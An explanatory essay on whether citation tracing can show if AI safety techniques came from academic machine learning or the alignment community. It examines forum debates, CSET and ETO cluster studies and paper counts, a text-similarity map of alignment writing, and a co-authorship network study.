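# Citation tracing as evidence of where AI safety techniques came from

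## What a citation records, and why the origins of safety techniques are disputed

Citation tracing means using the references in a piece of research, directly or through a chain of papers, to infer what it drew on. Sociologists and historians of science took it up in the 1960s, after the Science Citation Index made it easy to look up which later papers cite a given one. In AI safety, it bears on a dispute about where techniques came from. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models train them on people's judgements of their answers, harden them against inputs designed to make them fail, and study their internal workings. Some people credit such techniques to academic machine learning, where work on robustness, interpretability and similar problems appears mainly through universities and conferences. Others credit the alignment community, a looser group of researchers concerned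 about advanced AI who came together around internet forums, nonprofits, fellowships and some company teams.

### The argument so far

Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, made the case for academia on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that pays for much of the alignment community's work. Leech was answering figures that made the field look tiny, such as a 2017 estimate by the careers group 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. The rival estimate started from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and then filtered for relevance:

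SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

SR is the share of academic AI work that bears on controlling very advanced AI. C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, and S is the share that goes into short-term safety. CS is the part of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety work that overlaps with the long-term problem. Leech then assumed that a unit of this academic work was 80% less effective than a unit aimed directly at the long-term problem. Even with this discount, the academic total was of at least the same order of magnitude as the effective altruist one.

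That result is hard to avoid with these numbers. After an 80% discount, 84,000 academics count as 16,800, so the filter needs to pass less than 0.6% of their work for them to match the 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, since late 2018. Leech acknowledged guessing the overlap shares. As a check, the post listed about nine academic contributions, including inverse reinforcement learning (inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour), TAMER (a 2009 method for training an agent from a person's feedback) and adversarial training.

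A forum commenter posting as Buck replied that effective altruists had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which would call for a much bigger discount than 80%. Buck argued that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will rarely solve its core problems by accident. Buck also pointed out that Leech had found nine academic contributions in two decades, then named two by effective altruists from the previous year that seemed more important.

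Neither Leech nor Buck had traced any citations. Leech used headcounts because they were easy to get, and agreed that weighting by value would be better. Buck's 70% was an impression, and Buck gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right. Another commenter thought that working on a relevant topic without knowing about the long-term danger might cut useful output by 10%, or by 98%. Leech also chose how to sort people into camps, guessing that a third of effective altruist safety work takes place at universities and counting that third as effective altruist. In a later comment, Leech asked for any proxy that could replace the headcount, and references are an obvious candidate.

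The argument has since moved on to particular techniques. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from late 2025, reports a complaint by researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies language with computers. They say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, skip the academic venues and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Dylan Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, credits the same field to Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Commenters under that essay asked whether interpretability would have started later or grown more slowly without the safety community. One of them offered citation counts for each company's recent papers, warning that Anthropic's were inaccurate because the company does not post to the preprint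 server arXiv. Such counts show how often later authors cite a company's papers, but they are weak evidence of whether the field needed the safety community to get started.

There are also competing accounts of where human-feedback training came from. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 timeline built from 323 events, describes a "clear lineage" from the 2016 agenda paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. Leech's list includes TAMER, which suggests a university predecessor seven years older than the agenda paper. The first account relies on the order of events, and the second on a resemblance between two methods. Both could be right, but this evidence doesn't establish what the researchers in 2017 actually used.

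Where safety techniques came from matters to funders deciding what to support. By Transformer's count, Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism and Transformer's main backer, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts about $764 million in itemised grants across the field, including $326 million for field-building such as fellowships and regranting funds. A donor who believes that universities would have produced the main techniques anyway has a reason to fund university labs or look for problems that universities neglect, while one who credits the alignment community has a reason to pay for more fellowships. *The role of academia in AI safety*, another EA Forum post, argues for the universities because the problem needs machine learning experts, not volunteers.

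Leech doubted that the academic contribution should change the priority of AI safety as a whole, because even counting academic work, the field is very small compared with investment in capabilities. A technique's origins are also an imperfect guide to the value of the next grant. One commenter thought mainstream research had helped alignment significantly so far, but expected its contributions to shrink relative to the amount of AI work.

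### Lineage and dependence

The research lineage of a technique is the earlier work it depended on, whether or not anyone cites that work. Researchers depended on earlier work if they would have done their own work differently without it. Similarity does not prove dependence, because two groups can arrive at the same method without any contact. Priority belongs to whoever published an idea first, even if they influenced nobody. Credit is the recognition a research community later gives through citations, prizes and names for things, and it can go to the wrong people.

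Dependence on earlier work is a matter of degree, and it is harder to judge when substitutes exist. If a team takes a method from one laboratory's paper when a second laboratory has published nearly the same method, the team's work might have come out much the same without the first paper. The commenter who started the thread under Matthews's essay made a similar argument about a whole field, saying that AI companies would have paid for interpretability anyway because customers do not want a black box. A reference list can help show what a team used, but it is not evidence of what the market would otherwise have supplied.

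Whether authors cite a work and whether they use it are separate questions, which leaves four cases. In the simplest, they do both. For example, *Co-Citation Analysis, Bibliographic Coupling, and Direct Citation* (Boyack and Klavans, 2010) cites a 1963 paper by Kessler for a way of linking documents, then applies that method to more than two million biomedical articles.

Authors also make courtesy citations, which are references made for context, credit or persuasion to work that did not shape their own. Copied misprints can point to some of these. *Citation Analysis*, Nicolaisen's review of theories of citing, describes Broadus's study of a 1975 sociobiology textbook that got one word wrong in the title of a 1964 article. Of 148 later papers that cited both the book and the article, 23% repeated the wrong title. Those authors probably copied the reference from the book or from one another.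 Some may still have read the article, so a copied misprint suggests a courtesy citation but does not prove it.

Omitted influence is the reverse case, in which earlier work shaped a paper but does not appear in its references. The omission need not involve bad faith. Merton described "obliteration by incorporation", in which a finding becomes so familiar that researchers stop citing its source. Cozzens (1981), in *Taking the Measure of Science*, gives the discovery papers of plate tectonics as an example. But famous papers can still be cited heavily. Lowry's 1951 paper on measuring protein received over 10,000 citations in 1979 alone, and Cozzens suspects that many were made out of habit.

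The last case is independent discovery. In 1973, Marshakova and Small independently proposed the same new measure of how closely two documents are related, Small in *Co-citation in the scientific literature*.

When two methods are similar and the later paper doesn't cite the earlier one, the missing citation could mean either an omitted influence or an independent discovery. The complaint about reinvented interpretability methods is hard to settle for this reason. If the newer researchers picked up a method in conversation and left out the source, the older work is part of their method's lineage. If they rediscovered it independently, the older work is not part of that lineage, though it still has priority and perhaps a claim to credit.

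### Three kinds of citation link

Citation studies build their maps from three kinds of link. Four papers, A (2010), B (2016), C (2020) and D (2021), are enough to show all three. C cites A and B, and D cites only B.

- **Direct citation** joins a paper to the papers in its reference list: C to A, C to B, and D to B.
- **Co-citation** joins A and B, because a later paper, C, cites both.
- **Bibliographic coupling** joins C and D, because both cite B.

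Co-citation and coupling each have a strength. Let c(x, y) be 1 if paper x cites paper y, and 0 otherwise. The co-citation strength of x and y is the number of papers that cite both, which is the sum of c(p, x) × c(p, y) over all papers p. Their coupling strength is the number of references they share, which is the sum of c(x, p) × c(y, p) over all p. In the example, A and B have a co-citation strength of 1, and C and D have a coupling strength of 1. If a fifth paper comes out in 2024 and cites A and B, their co-citation strength rises to 2. The coupling strength of C and D will always be 1 because their reference lists no longer change.

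Direct citation matters most for questions of lineage, because it is the only kind of link that records a later paper pointing to an earlier one. A hundred papers could cite A and B together even if no one who wrote B had ever heard of A. Direct citation is less useful for sorting papers into topics. Boyack and Klavans grouped 2,153,769 articles from 2004 to 2008 by each kind of link, then checked whether the articles in a group used similar language and whether articles from the same grant landed together. Bibliographic coupling was slightly more accurate than co-citation, and direct citation was the least accurate by far, partly because it needs a long span of years to gather enough links. A map that groups safety papers well, such as the research clusters that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology builds, can therefore be a poor guide to who learned from whom.

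Direct citation also finds only links between papers in the dataset. If the dataset leaves out A and B, no direct links remain in the example, but coupling still joins C and D as long as their reference lists still include B.

A citation database stores records of documents and the references each one makes, so that a computer can follow citations in both directions. To register a reference, the database must hold the citing document, extract its reference list, and match the entry to the right record using details such as author, title and year. Errors in references make this matching harder. In one study that Nicolaisen reviews, almost a quarter of the references in six medical journals contained at least one mistake, some serious enough to keep a reader from finding the article. A forum post that credits an idea through a link in the middle of a sentence may have no reference list to extract.

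### Why authors cite

Sociologists of science have two classic accounts of what authors are doing when they cite. In Robert Merton's account, science has a norm he called communism, under which findings belong to the community and scientists receive recognition in return for sharing them. References serve "to repay intellectual debts". In 1965 Norman Kaplan turned this into a rule, which Cozzens summarises as giving colleagues credit by citing their work when you draw on it. The rule protects people who publish, because otherwise someone else could use their ideas and claim them. Kaplan suspected that scientists didn't fully follow the rule, noting that reference lists are short compared with the long list of influences on any scientist.

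In "Referencing as Persuasion" (1977), Nigel Gilbert argued that nobody can tell at a glance whether a result is new, important and true, so authors have to convince their readers, partly through their references. They will therefore favour work that their readers already respect. He wrote that they may cite some of it "to shine in their reflected glory" even where it has little to do with the paper's content.

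In 2003, Moed and Garfield tested the cynical reading of Gilbert, in which citing is mostly name-dropping. They reasoned that authors who cite to impress would keep the famous papers when they list only a few references. Nicolaisen reports that in all four fields they examined, shorter reference lists instead had a smaller share of authoritative papers. This is evidence against name-dropping as the main motive, but it is consistent with the milder claim that authors choose references with an audience in mind.

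Even the milder claim matters for safety techniques. On Merton's account, a missing reference is fair evidence that the authors did not use the work, while on Gilbert's it may mean only that the work would not have impressed readers. A company team writing for a machine learning conference would have reason to cite respected university papers and leave out the forum post that gave them the idea, so a trace of their references would be biased towards academia. The bias could be the opposite for authors who write for the forums.

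Defenders of citation analysis grant much of this. Small (1976), in *Structural dynamics*, acknowledged that reasons for citing vary enormously but held that most references "establish valid conceptual links", a weaker relation than dependence. In a 1987 passage that Nicolaisen quotes, he conceded that no single reference list is a complete record of influences and defended references as an indicator "in the aggregate". Averaging over many papers removes random errors but not a bias that the papers share, and Gilbert's account would predict such a bias between two communities with different audiences. Averaging also can't help with the many disputes over origins that concern only one paper and one or two possible predecessors.

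## The CSET cluster study of robustness, interpretability and reward learning

A citation database lets researchers look for safety research without first deciding who belongs to which community. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, keeps a Map of Science that sorts research papers from around the world into clusters, mainly according to which papers cite each other. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used the map to see who was working on three kinds of safety research: robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Robustness research aims to keep AI systems working when conditions change or somebody attacks them. In reward learning, a system infers its goal, often from a person's behaviour or feedback, instead of pursuing one its designers wrote down.

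Toner and Acharya set out to describe a field and did not trace where any technique came from. Readers could easily mistake a map of clusters for a family tree, so it helps to know how CSET groups papers into clusters.

### How CSET builds the map

Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, describe the method behind the map that Toner and Acharya used. They merged Web of Science, Dimensions, Microsoft Academic Graph and the Chinese National Knowledge Infrastructure, which together held 382.8 million records. To remove duplicates, they treated two records as the same document if they agreed on at least three of six details (title, abstract, year, authors' surnames, digital identifier and citations), or if their titles and abstracts were nearly identical. That left 237.6 million documents. The team then kept only the 108.9 million articles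 with at least one recorded reference or citation, because a document without links can't be placed in a citation network.

The recorded citation links are incomplete. The Chinese database came without links, so the team matched its references to article titles by computer and found a match for about half of the non-Chinese references. The rate for Web of Science was about 75%.

To make the clusters, the team started with the 54.7 million articles that had both a reference and a citation, and linked them by 1.4 billion direct citations. They then ran the Leiden algorithm, which searches for the grouping with the highest modularity. Modularity is the density of links inside the clusters minus the density that random assignment would produce. The team tuned the algorithm to give clusters of several hundred papers on average and deleted any with fewer than 50, which left 126,915 clusters. They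 then took each article that still had no cluster, counted its links to every cluster in both directions, and assigned it to the cluster with the most links. About four million articles were too weakly connected to place.

Boyack and Klavans, who both helped write the 2021 paper, had earlier compared ways of grouping five years of biomedical papers, and direct citation came last. The map covers a much longer period, which gives papers more chances to link to each other. But when the team tested the quality of its clusters using review articles, which usually cover one coherent topic, on average only 24% of a review's references fell in the same cluster as the review. Many citations therefore cross cluster boundaries, and much of what a paper drew on may lie outside its own cluster.

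Today's Map of Science shows different clusters because CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which now runs the map, rebuilt them in December 2025. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that some of the old clusters might have held articles on very different subjects "simply because one happened to cite another". The new method links articles by the similarity of their titles and abstracts as well as by citations. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the new dataset, the Leiden algorithm divides this combined network into about 91,000 clusters.

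This should make the clusters more coherent as topics, but it makes them worse evidence about citation. Two articles can now share a cluster because they use the same vocabulary, even if neither cites the other and they have no references in common. The 2022 study used the older, citation-only clusters, so its results are unaffected, but anyone repeating the study now would face this problem.

### From 42 clusters to eight

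Toner and Acharya began with keywords from three overviews of the field: a 2018 post by safety researchers at DeepMind, a list of example topics for a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and a 2018 literature review on the safety of artificial general intelligence. So although the papers could come from anywhere, the categories came largely from people in or close to the alignment community. The robustness keywords included "adversarial example", "safe exploration" and "error correction". The interpretability keywords were "transparency" and any word beginning with "interpretab" or "explainab". The reward-learning keywords mixed standard academic terms, such as "inverse reinforcement learning" and "imitation learning", with alignment terms such as "corrigibility" (whether people can correct an AI system) and "wireheading" (a system tampering with its own reward).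 They left out "distributional shift" because researchers across machine learning use it.

Next they looked for clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half of the papers were about AI, and found 42. They deliberately set the 5% threshold low so that a cluster could qualify with only a few papers that used the right words, and bring in many others that dealt with the same problem in different terms.

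They then read the titles of 20 to 30 papers from the last five years in each cluster: the ten most cited, the ten with the most links to the rest of the cluster, and up to ten reviews. This cut the list to 13 clusters. They dropped clusters on visual navigation, electronic health records and spelling correction, among others. The spelling cluster had probably made the list because of the term "error correction".

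In the last step, they drew a random sample of papers from each of the 13 clusters and judged each paper's relevance from its title and abstract. They made the samples large enough for a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and discarded clusters where less than 40% of the sampled papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, containing 15,197 papers.

| Area | What the cluster contains | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
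| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | Almost only adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors, with some cybersecurity | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Many techniques for making models easier to interpret, especially neural networks | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
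| Reward learning | Robots learning from people and working with them, mostly from demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback and demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% in the main table, 56% in the appendix |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% in the main table, 59% in the appendix |

The 40% cut-off had little effect on which clusters were kept. The highest score among the five rejected clusters was 28%, and the lowest among the eight kept was 62% or 56%, depending on which table is right, so any cut-off between 30% and 55% would have given the same list. The earlier choices mattered more, especially the keywords and the decisions about what counted as relevant.

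The two tables give different percentages of relevant papers for two of the reward-learning clusters, and Toner and Acharya don't explain why. The difference between 62% and 59% is well within the margin of error, but the difference between 81% and 56% is not, and it amounts to about 340 papers. Across all three reward-learning clusters, 72% of the papers are relevant by the main table's figures and 63% by the appendix's. This complicates the question of origins because the cluster with the larger gap is the one that contains work on learning from human feedback.

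Toner and Acharya listed the most-cited papers for each area, not for each cluster. In robustness, the top two were the papers that brought adversarial examples to the field's attention. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2014) showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier label a school bus as an ostrich. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015) offered an explanation and had more than 6,000 citations. In interpretability, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), an early method for seeing what happens inside image-recognition networks, had more than twice as many citations as the next paper. The most-cited works in reward learning were a 2009 survey of robots learning from demonstrations, followed by papers on inverse reinforcement learning from 2004 and 2000.

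Toner and Acharya called these papers foundational because they seemed to have become touchstones for later work. That fairly describes how people cite them, but is a weaker claim than saying that later work depended on them. Such papers attract courtesy citations, and a citation total doesn't separate those from citations by people who used the method. In a later summary with the same title, Acharya (2022) asked whether these papers had driven the field's growth at all, or whether events such as the Asilomar conference on AI had.

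Regulation is another possible source. In the interpretability clusters, the European Union came a close second to the United States. Toner and Acharya thought one reason might be the EU's 2016 privacy law, which some lawyers read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. If Toner and Acharya are right, some of this research exists because of a regulation that may appear in few reference lists, and it would have gone ahead without either of the communities that now claim credit.

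### Where the safety work landed

All three reward-learning clusters were in human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots work together. Toner and Acharya thought this made sense, because most reward learning involves reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error with rewards), which researchers had used most in robotics. They knew of individual researchers who worked on reward learning because goals are hard to specify. But much of the work seemed to have other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users, and they concluded that reward learning might be "a more awkward fit" for the AI safety label than robustness or interpretability.

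The original motive for research doesn't matter when tracing its lineage. If a company team took a training method from a robotics laboratory, the robotics paper is an ancestor of the team's work even if its only aim was a more helpful robot. The clusters show that universities had a substantial literature on learning from people. That makes an academic ancestry for human-feedback training plausible, as Leech suggested by listing TAMER, but the clusters don't show that anyone who later trained a language model drew on this literature.

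The study could also have missed the later papers that matter most. Toner and Acharya warned that reward-learning papers using deep reinforcement learning might fall into a general deep reinforcement learning cluster, which they would not have counted. The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences is one such paper.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in a different cluster, a group of 1,268 papers about the future of AI that Toner and Acharya noticed while exploring the map and described in an appendix. The cluster had failed their test because fewer than half of its papers were about AI by CSET's measure, and they judged only 41% of its papers relevant to safety. Its most-cited work by far was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular 2005 book that predicted machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence within a few decades. *Concrete Problems* came second,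 ahead of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*.

This is an odd place for *Concrete Problems*, which AI researchers wrote to turn philosophical worries into technical problems, and which *A genealogy of AI safety* puts at the start of a line leading to the 2017 preferences paper. Technical researchers might have taken little from it, but its position on the map can't establish that, because each paper has only one cluster, however many fields cite it. Hundreds of robustness papers could have cited *Concrete Problems* without changing its cluster, as long as its links to the literature on AI futures were stronger. A better test would count how many papers in the technical clusters cite it and look at what they cite it for. Toner and Acharya didn't need that count for their purposes and did not report one.

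Toner and Acharya also screened out clusters that contained some relevant papers. One held 339 papers on disentanglement, which means training a model so that separate parts of its internal representation correspond to separate features of the world, such as an object's shape and its colour. Disentangled models are easier to interpret, but researchers often pursue them for other reasons, so Toner and Acharya judged only 12% of these papers relevant. Another cluster held 548 papers on natural language processing, including work on how neural networks represent language. They judged 16% of these relevant, but called that figure especially tentative because it was so hard to separate relevant papers from irrelevant ones.

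These decisions are reasonable for a survey of safety research, though not entirely consistent, since reward learning stayed in even though people also study it for reasons other than safety. They are a bigger problem for a study of origins. Researchers disagree about whether current interpretability methods descend from disentanglement, and the complaint that newcomers reinvent older methods comes from natural language processing. Because the study removed both clusters before describing interpretability, it can't be evidence that the field drew little from them.

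### Why sharing a cluster does not establish descent

A paper's cluster can be far from its lineage. Suppose paper P presents a new way to train AI systems from people's feedback. Its authors got the idea from a forum post, which they did not cite. Their introduction cites ten robotics papers as background, none of which affected their work.

Now apply the rule that Rahkovsky and colleagues used for articles without a cluster. With c(x, y) as before (1 if x cites y, otherwise 0), the strength of the connection between P and a cluster K is

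L(P, K) = the sum of c(P, q) + c(q, P) over all papers q in K

and P joins the cluster with the highest L. P has ten links to the robotics cluster and none to the cluster of alignment papers, so it lands in robotics. But without the robotics papers, P would only have had a shorter introduction, while without the forum post its authors would not have had the idea. The map has put P with ten papers it didn't depend on, and has no record of the source that it did.

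Even if P had cited the forum post, and the database had a record of the post in the alignment cluster, P would still have been placed in the robotics cluster. It would have had ten links to robotics and one to alignment.

P's placement can also change later. If twelve papers in the alignment cluster cite P, it will have twelve links to alignment and ten to robotics, because L counts links in both directions. The same rule would then move P to the alignment cluster, even though its origins haven't changed. Its placement would reflect the papers that cite it rather than the papers it cites.

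The opposite error is just as easy to make. A paper whose method came from a robotics laboratory could be grouped with alignment papers because it opens by citing ten works on the dangers of advanced AI. The toy network therefore doesn't support either side of the dispute over credit. The Leiden algorithm, which places most of the well-connected papers, is more complicated than this rule because it uses the whole network at once, but it relies on the same links and also misses uncited sources.

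Adding text similarity would not solve the problem. It might move P closer to papers that describe similar methods, but those could include its real predecessors, independent discoveries, and later papers that copied P.

ETO's *Documentation* for the Map of Science gives a similar warning. The map is a snapshot, so users can't see how an area's participants or concepts have changed over time, including how lines of research branch and merge. Someone reconstructing a lineage would want to see those changes.

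Toner and Acharya asked readers to treat their study as an "initial, exploratory look" that rested on many subjective judgements. The eight clusters included papers they would not have called safety research, and they thought many relevant papers were probably scattered across other clusters. They acknowledged that the results depended heavily on the keywords. As an informal check, they repeated some of the searches with Chinese translations and found no additional clusters.

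CSET's August 2021 update to the map dissolved all eight clusters after Toner and Acharya had chosen them but before they published. They listed the closest match for each in the new map, but the change of method in December 2025 replaced those clusters too, and ETO advises users to treat the current ones as new and separate entities. Readers can check Toner and Acharya's reasoning, but they can't find the same groups of papers in the current map.

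### Later counts of safety papers

Toner and Acharya compared their 15,197 papers with the more than 1.9 million in all clusters where most papers were about AI, and found that safety research came to about 0.8% of AI research. This gives a rough check on the overlap shares that Leech had to guess. If 0.8% of the work of 84,000 academics is relevant, that is equivalent to the work of 672 people. Leech's 80% discount reduces that to 134, compared with 94 Alignment Forum posters. A discount of 86% would make the two groups equal. Many of the papers probably have little bearing on very advanced AI, and some came from companies. The cluster study therefore makes Leech's conclusion look possible but fragile, because it still depends on the size of the discount, which can't be determined by counting papers.

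The Observatory has since produced larger counts with a method that does not use clusters. This method uses ETO's own definition of AI safety research, which is work focused on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with few harmful side effects, once people use them in real conditions. The definition is deliberately broad and includes robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, bias, testing, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. It ordinarily excludes research agendas, and papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for future work are less likely to qualify. *Concrete Problems* would therefore probably not count, and neither would much of the forum writing for which the alignment community claims credit, even if the database contained it.

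To apply the definition, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. ETO's *Documentation* for its article database, the Merged Academic Corpus, reports that when other researchers independently marked 256 of them, the two sets of judgements agreed 75% of the time. The team then wrote 83 simple rules, most of them based on particular words or dates, and used them to train a classifier that could sort the rest of the English-language AI literature. On articles held back for testing, 73.1% of those the classifier flagged were safety research, and it flagged 79.8% of all the safety research. False alarms raise the count and missed articles lower it, so if these rates held for the whole literature, a count of 45,000 would imply a true figure of about 41,000. But the test articles included many that the team had picked for their likely relevance,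 so the rate of false alarms in the wider literature may well be higher.

ETO's first count, in *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), found about 30,000 safety articles published between 2017 and 2022, with 315% growth over the period. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, with 312% growth. In both counts, safety made up about 2% of AI research. The newest figures, on ETO's *AI safety* topic page, cover 2019 to 2024. They include 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of roughly 56,000.

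The three counts should not be read as a trend. The share of articles with American authors was 40% in the first count, 30% in the second and 21% in the third. That means about 13,500 American articles in the second count and fewer than 12,000 in the third, although the period covered changed only by replacing 2018 with 2024, and American output was 66% higher in 2024 than in 2019. Changes in the data are a more likely explanation than a collapse in American research. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, from 2025, reports that the Observatory stopped using Web of Science, which removed about 7% of its publications, and corrected the recorded affiliations of many authors, which lowered some countries' counts.

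A third analysis also used the clusters but started from different terms. In *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) took 13 terms, including "fairness", "privacy", "reliability" and "security", from a risk management framework by the US standards agency NIST. They found 322,209 AI papers that used at least one of the terms, 14% of the AI papers in CSET's database. In 18 clusters, at least a quarter of the papers used one or more of the terms. Six of these clusters dealt with adversarial attacks and four with deep learning in general, and the others covered subjects such as federated learning, algorithmic fairness and explainable AI.

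Four of the 18 were the closest matches for clusters in the earlier study, namely all three robustness clusters and the larger of the two on interpretability. None was about reward learning. Research on teaching robots was still being published, but NIST's vocabulary, which reflects the concerns of regulators and companies, has no term for it, while the alignment community's overviews had several. Robustness appears whichever list one starts from, which suggests that it is a real and well-defined area of research, but whether reward learning appears as part of safety depends on who wrote the list.

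Wording also affects which papers look influential. Toney and Probasco ranked the papers cited most often in the 18 clusters and described them as the most influential for research on trustworthy AI. *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, a paper on explaining the predictions of classifiers, came first with 4,364 citations from the clusters. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* is not in the top ten, even though it had more than 6,000 citations by the time of the earlier study and four of the listed papers continue its line of work. Every paper in the ranking uses one of the 13 keywords, so this paper may be missing because of the words in its title and abstract.

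The same effect can inflate growth. In the largest cluster on adversarial attacks, the share of papers using a trustworthy-AI keyword rose from 25% to 57% as the cluster expanded after 2017. Some of this rise may reflect new interest in safety, and some may come from authors describing familiar work in newly fashionable terms. The Observatory's classifier, which learned largely from rules about words, could wrongly count such a change in language as new safety research.

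ETO's *Who cares about trust?*, a post about the 18 clusters, counted 29,858 articles in them from the previous five years, close to the roughly 30,000 in the Observatory's first count of safety articles. It treated this as a very rough comparison because the two sets only partly overlap. The clusters include work on privacy, most of which the Observatory's definition of safety excludes.

Even a perfect count of papers would not show which pieces of work led to which others. All 4,406 papers in the cluster on adversarial examples might have influenced how companies harden their models, or only five might have. Paper counts also do not show who produced the techniques. The Observatory's newest list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes Robert Bosch, the German engineering firm, with 93 articles, and Baidu, in last place with 76, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

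## Other quantitative maps of the safety literature

Much of the alignment community's writing never appears in the journals and conferences that CSET's database covers. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) included some of it by comparing the wording of documents, which works even for documents without reference lists. Other researchers have mapped safety research by shared authors, shared vocabulary and, in one related case, citations between fields. The maps differ on how connected the field is, largely because each team collected different documents and defined safety research differently.

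### Papers and forum posts on one map

Kirchner and colleagues collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 arXiv papers on alignment, which they found mainly through the field's bibliographies. They also gathered blogs, books, wiki entries and transcripts of talks, but mapped only the posts and papers because their format was consistent enough for a computer to analyse.

They ran each document's title and abstract through SPECTER, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI that turns a text into 768 numbers, with similar numbers for related texts. For forum posts, which often have no abstract, they used the first two to five paragraphs instead. They then split the documents into five clusters with k-means, an algorithm that finds a chosen number of central points and assigns each document to the nearest one. They labeled the clusters themselves, based on who published most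 in each and what the articles were about.

| Cluster | Documents | Most prolific authors | Main outlet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent alignment (systems that act in an environment) | 567 | Levine, Abbeel, Dragan | arXiv |
| Alignment foundations (formal and conceptual groundwork) | 988 | Armstrong, Garrabrant, Demski | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment (systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models) | 593 | Steinhardt, Hendrycks, Hubinger | arXiv |
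| AI governance | 383 | Kokotajlo, Dafoe, Worley | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment (working out what people want) | 670 | Armstrong, Byrnes, Christiano | Alignment Forum |

The cluster sizes are approximate at best, since they add up to 3,201 but the two sources together held only 2,845 documents. Still, theory clearly appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. The three most prolific authors in agent alignment are Berkeley academics known for robotics and reinforcement learning, which fits Toner and Acharya's finding that reward learning falls within human-robot interaction.

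In a forum summary of the study, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the team described alignment foundations as "largely disconnected" from the two applied clusters. The map measures distance in wording, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that forum theory led to applied techniques. An engineer could read a forum post about corrigibility, run an experiment because of it, and write a paper that uses none of the post's vocabulary. The team also listed formatting differences between forum posts and arXiv papers as a source of bias, and a commenter noticed that one axis seemed to separate academic from forum style. When the team added more arXiv papers, some landed between alignment foundations and agent alignment, so part of the gap came from missing documents.

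Kirchner and colleagues also called alignment foundations "the historical origin" of alignment research because it dominates the early years of their dataset. That is weak evidence, since they built the dataset from alignment bibliographies and an alignment forum. The dataset could include an older university paper only if someone in the alignment community had already listed it as alignment research.

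Nor is the text map a fully independent check on citation maps, because SPECTER's developers used citations to teach it which papers are related.

The team did use citations to gather 1,679 arXiv papers that the 707 alignment papers cited but that were not about alignment themselves. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their text. It scored 0.75, meaning that, given a random paper from each group, it rates the alignment paper as more alignment-like about three times in four. Random guessing would score 0.5. The 1,679 papers are a list of possible academic sources of alignment work, but the team used them only as a contrast for the classifier. The list also covers only work that alignment papers cited. To learn whether university researchers drew on alignment papers in turn, someone would have to collect the outside papers that cite them.

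### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) linked people rather than texts to see how much AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers, who focus on present harms such as discrimination. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They classified each author by the keywords in that author's papers and linked co-authors.

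Roytburg and Miller's headline figure is 83.1%, the share of links in their network that join two people from the same community. They took this to mean that over four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That reading is problematic because, by their own classification, 51% of the 4,564 people in the network had both safety and ethics keywords in their work. The network includes only authors with at least two papers.

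The published percentages match a calculation that has only two groups in it. Let a be the number of links between two safety researchers, b the number between two ethics researchers, and x the number that cross between the groups. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links stay inside safety, so a / (a + x) = 0.735 and a = 2.77x. For ethics the figure is 68.2%, so b = 2.14x. The overall share is then

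(a + b) / (a + b + x) = (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

which is the headline figure. It seems that the calculation either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. These are the people most likely to carry ideas across, so the true separation is probably smaller than 83.1% suggests.

Another of Roytburg and Miller's results suggests the same thing. Of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected within five steps through shared co-authors, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. The gap is real, but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps, so ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

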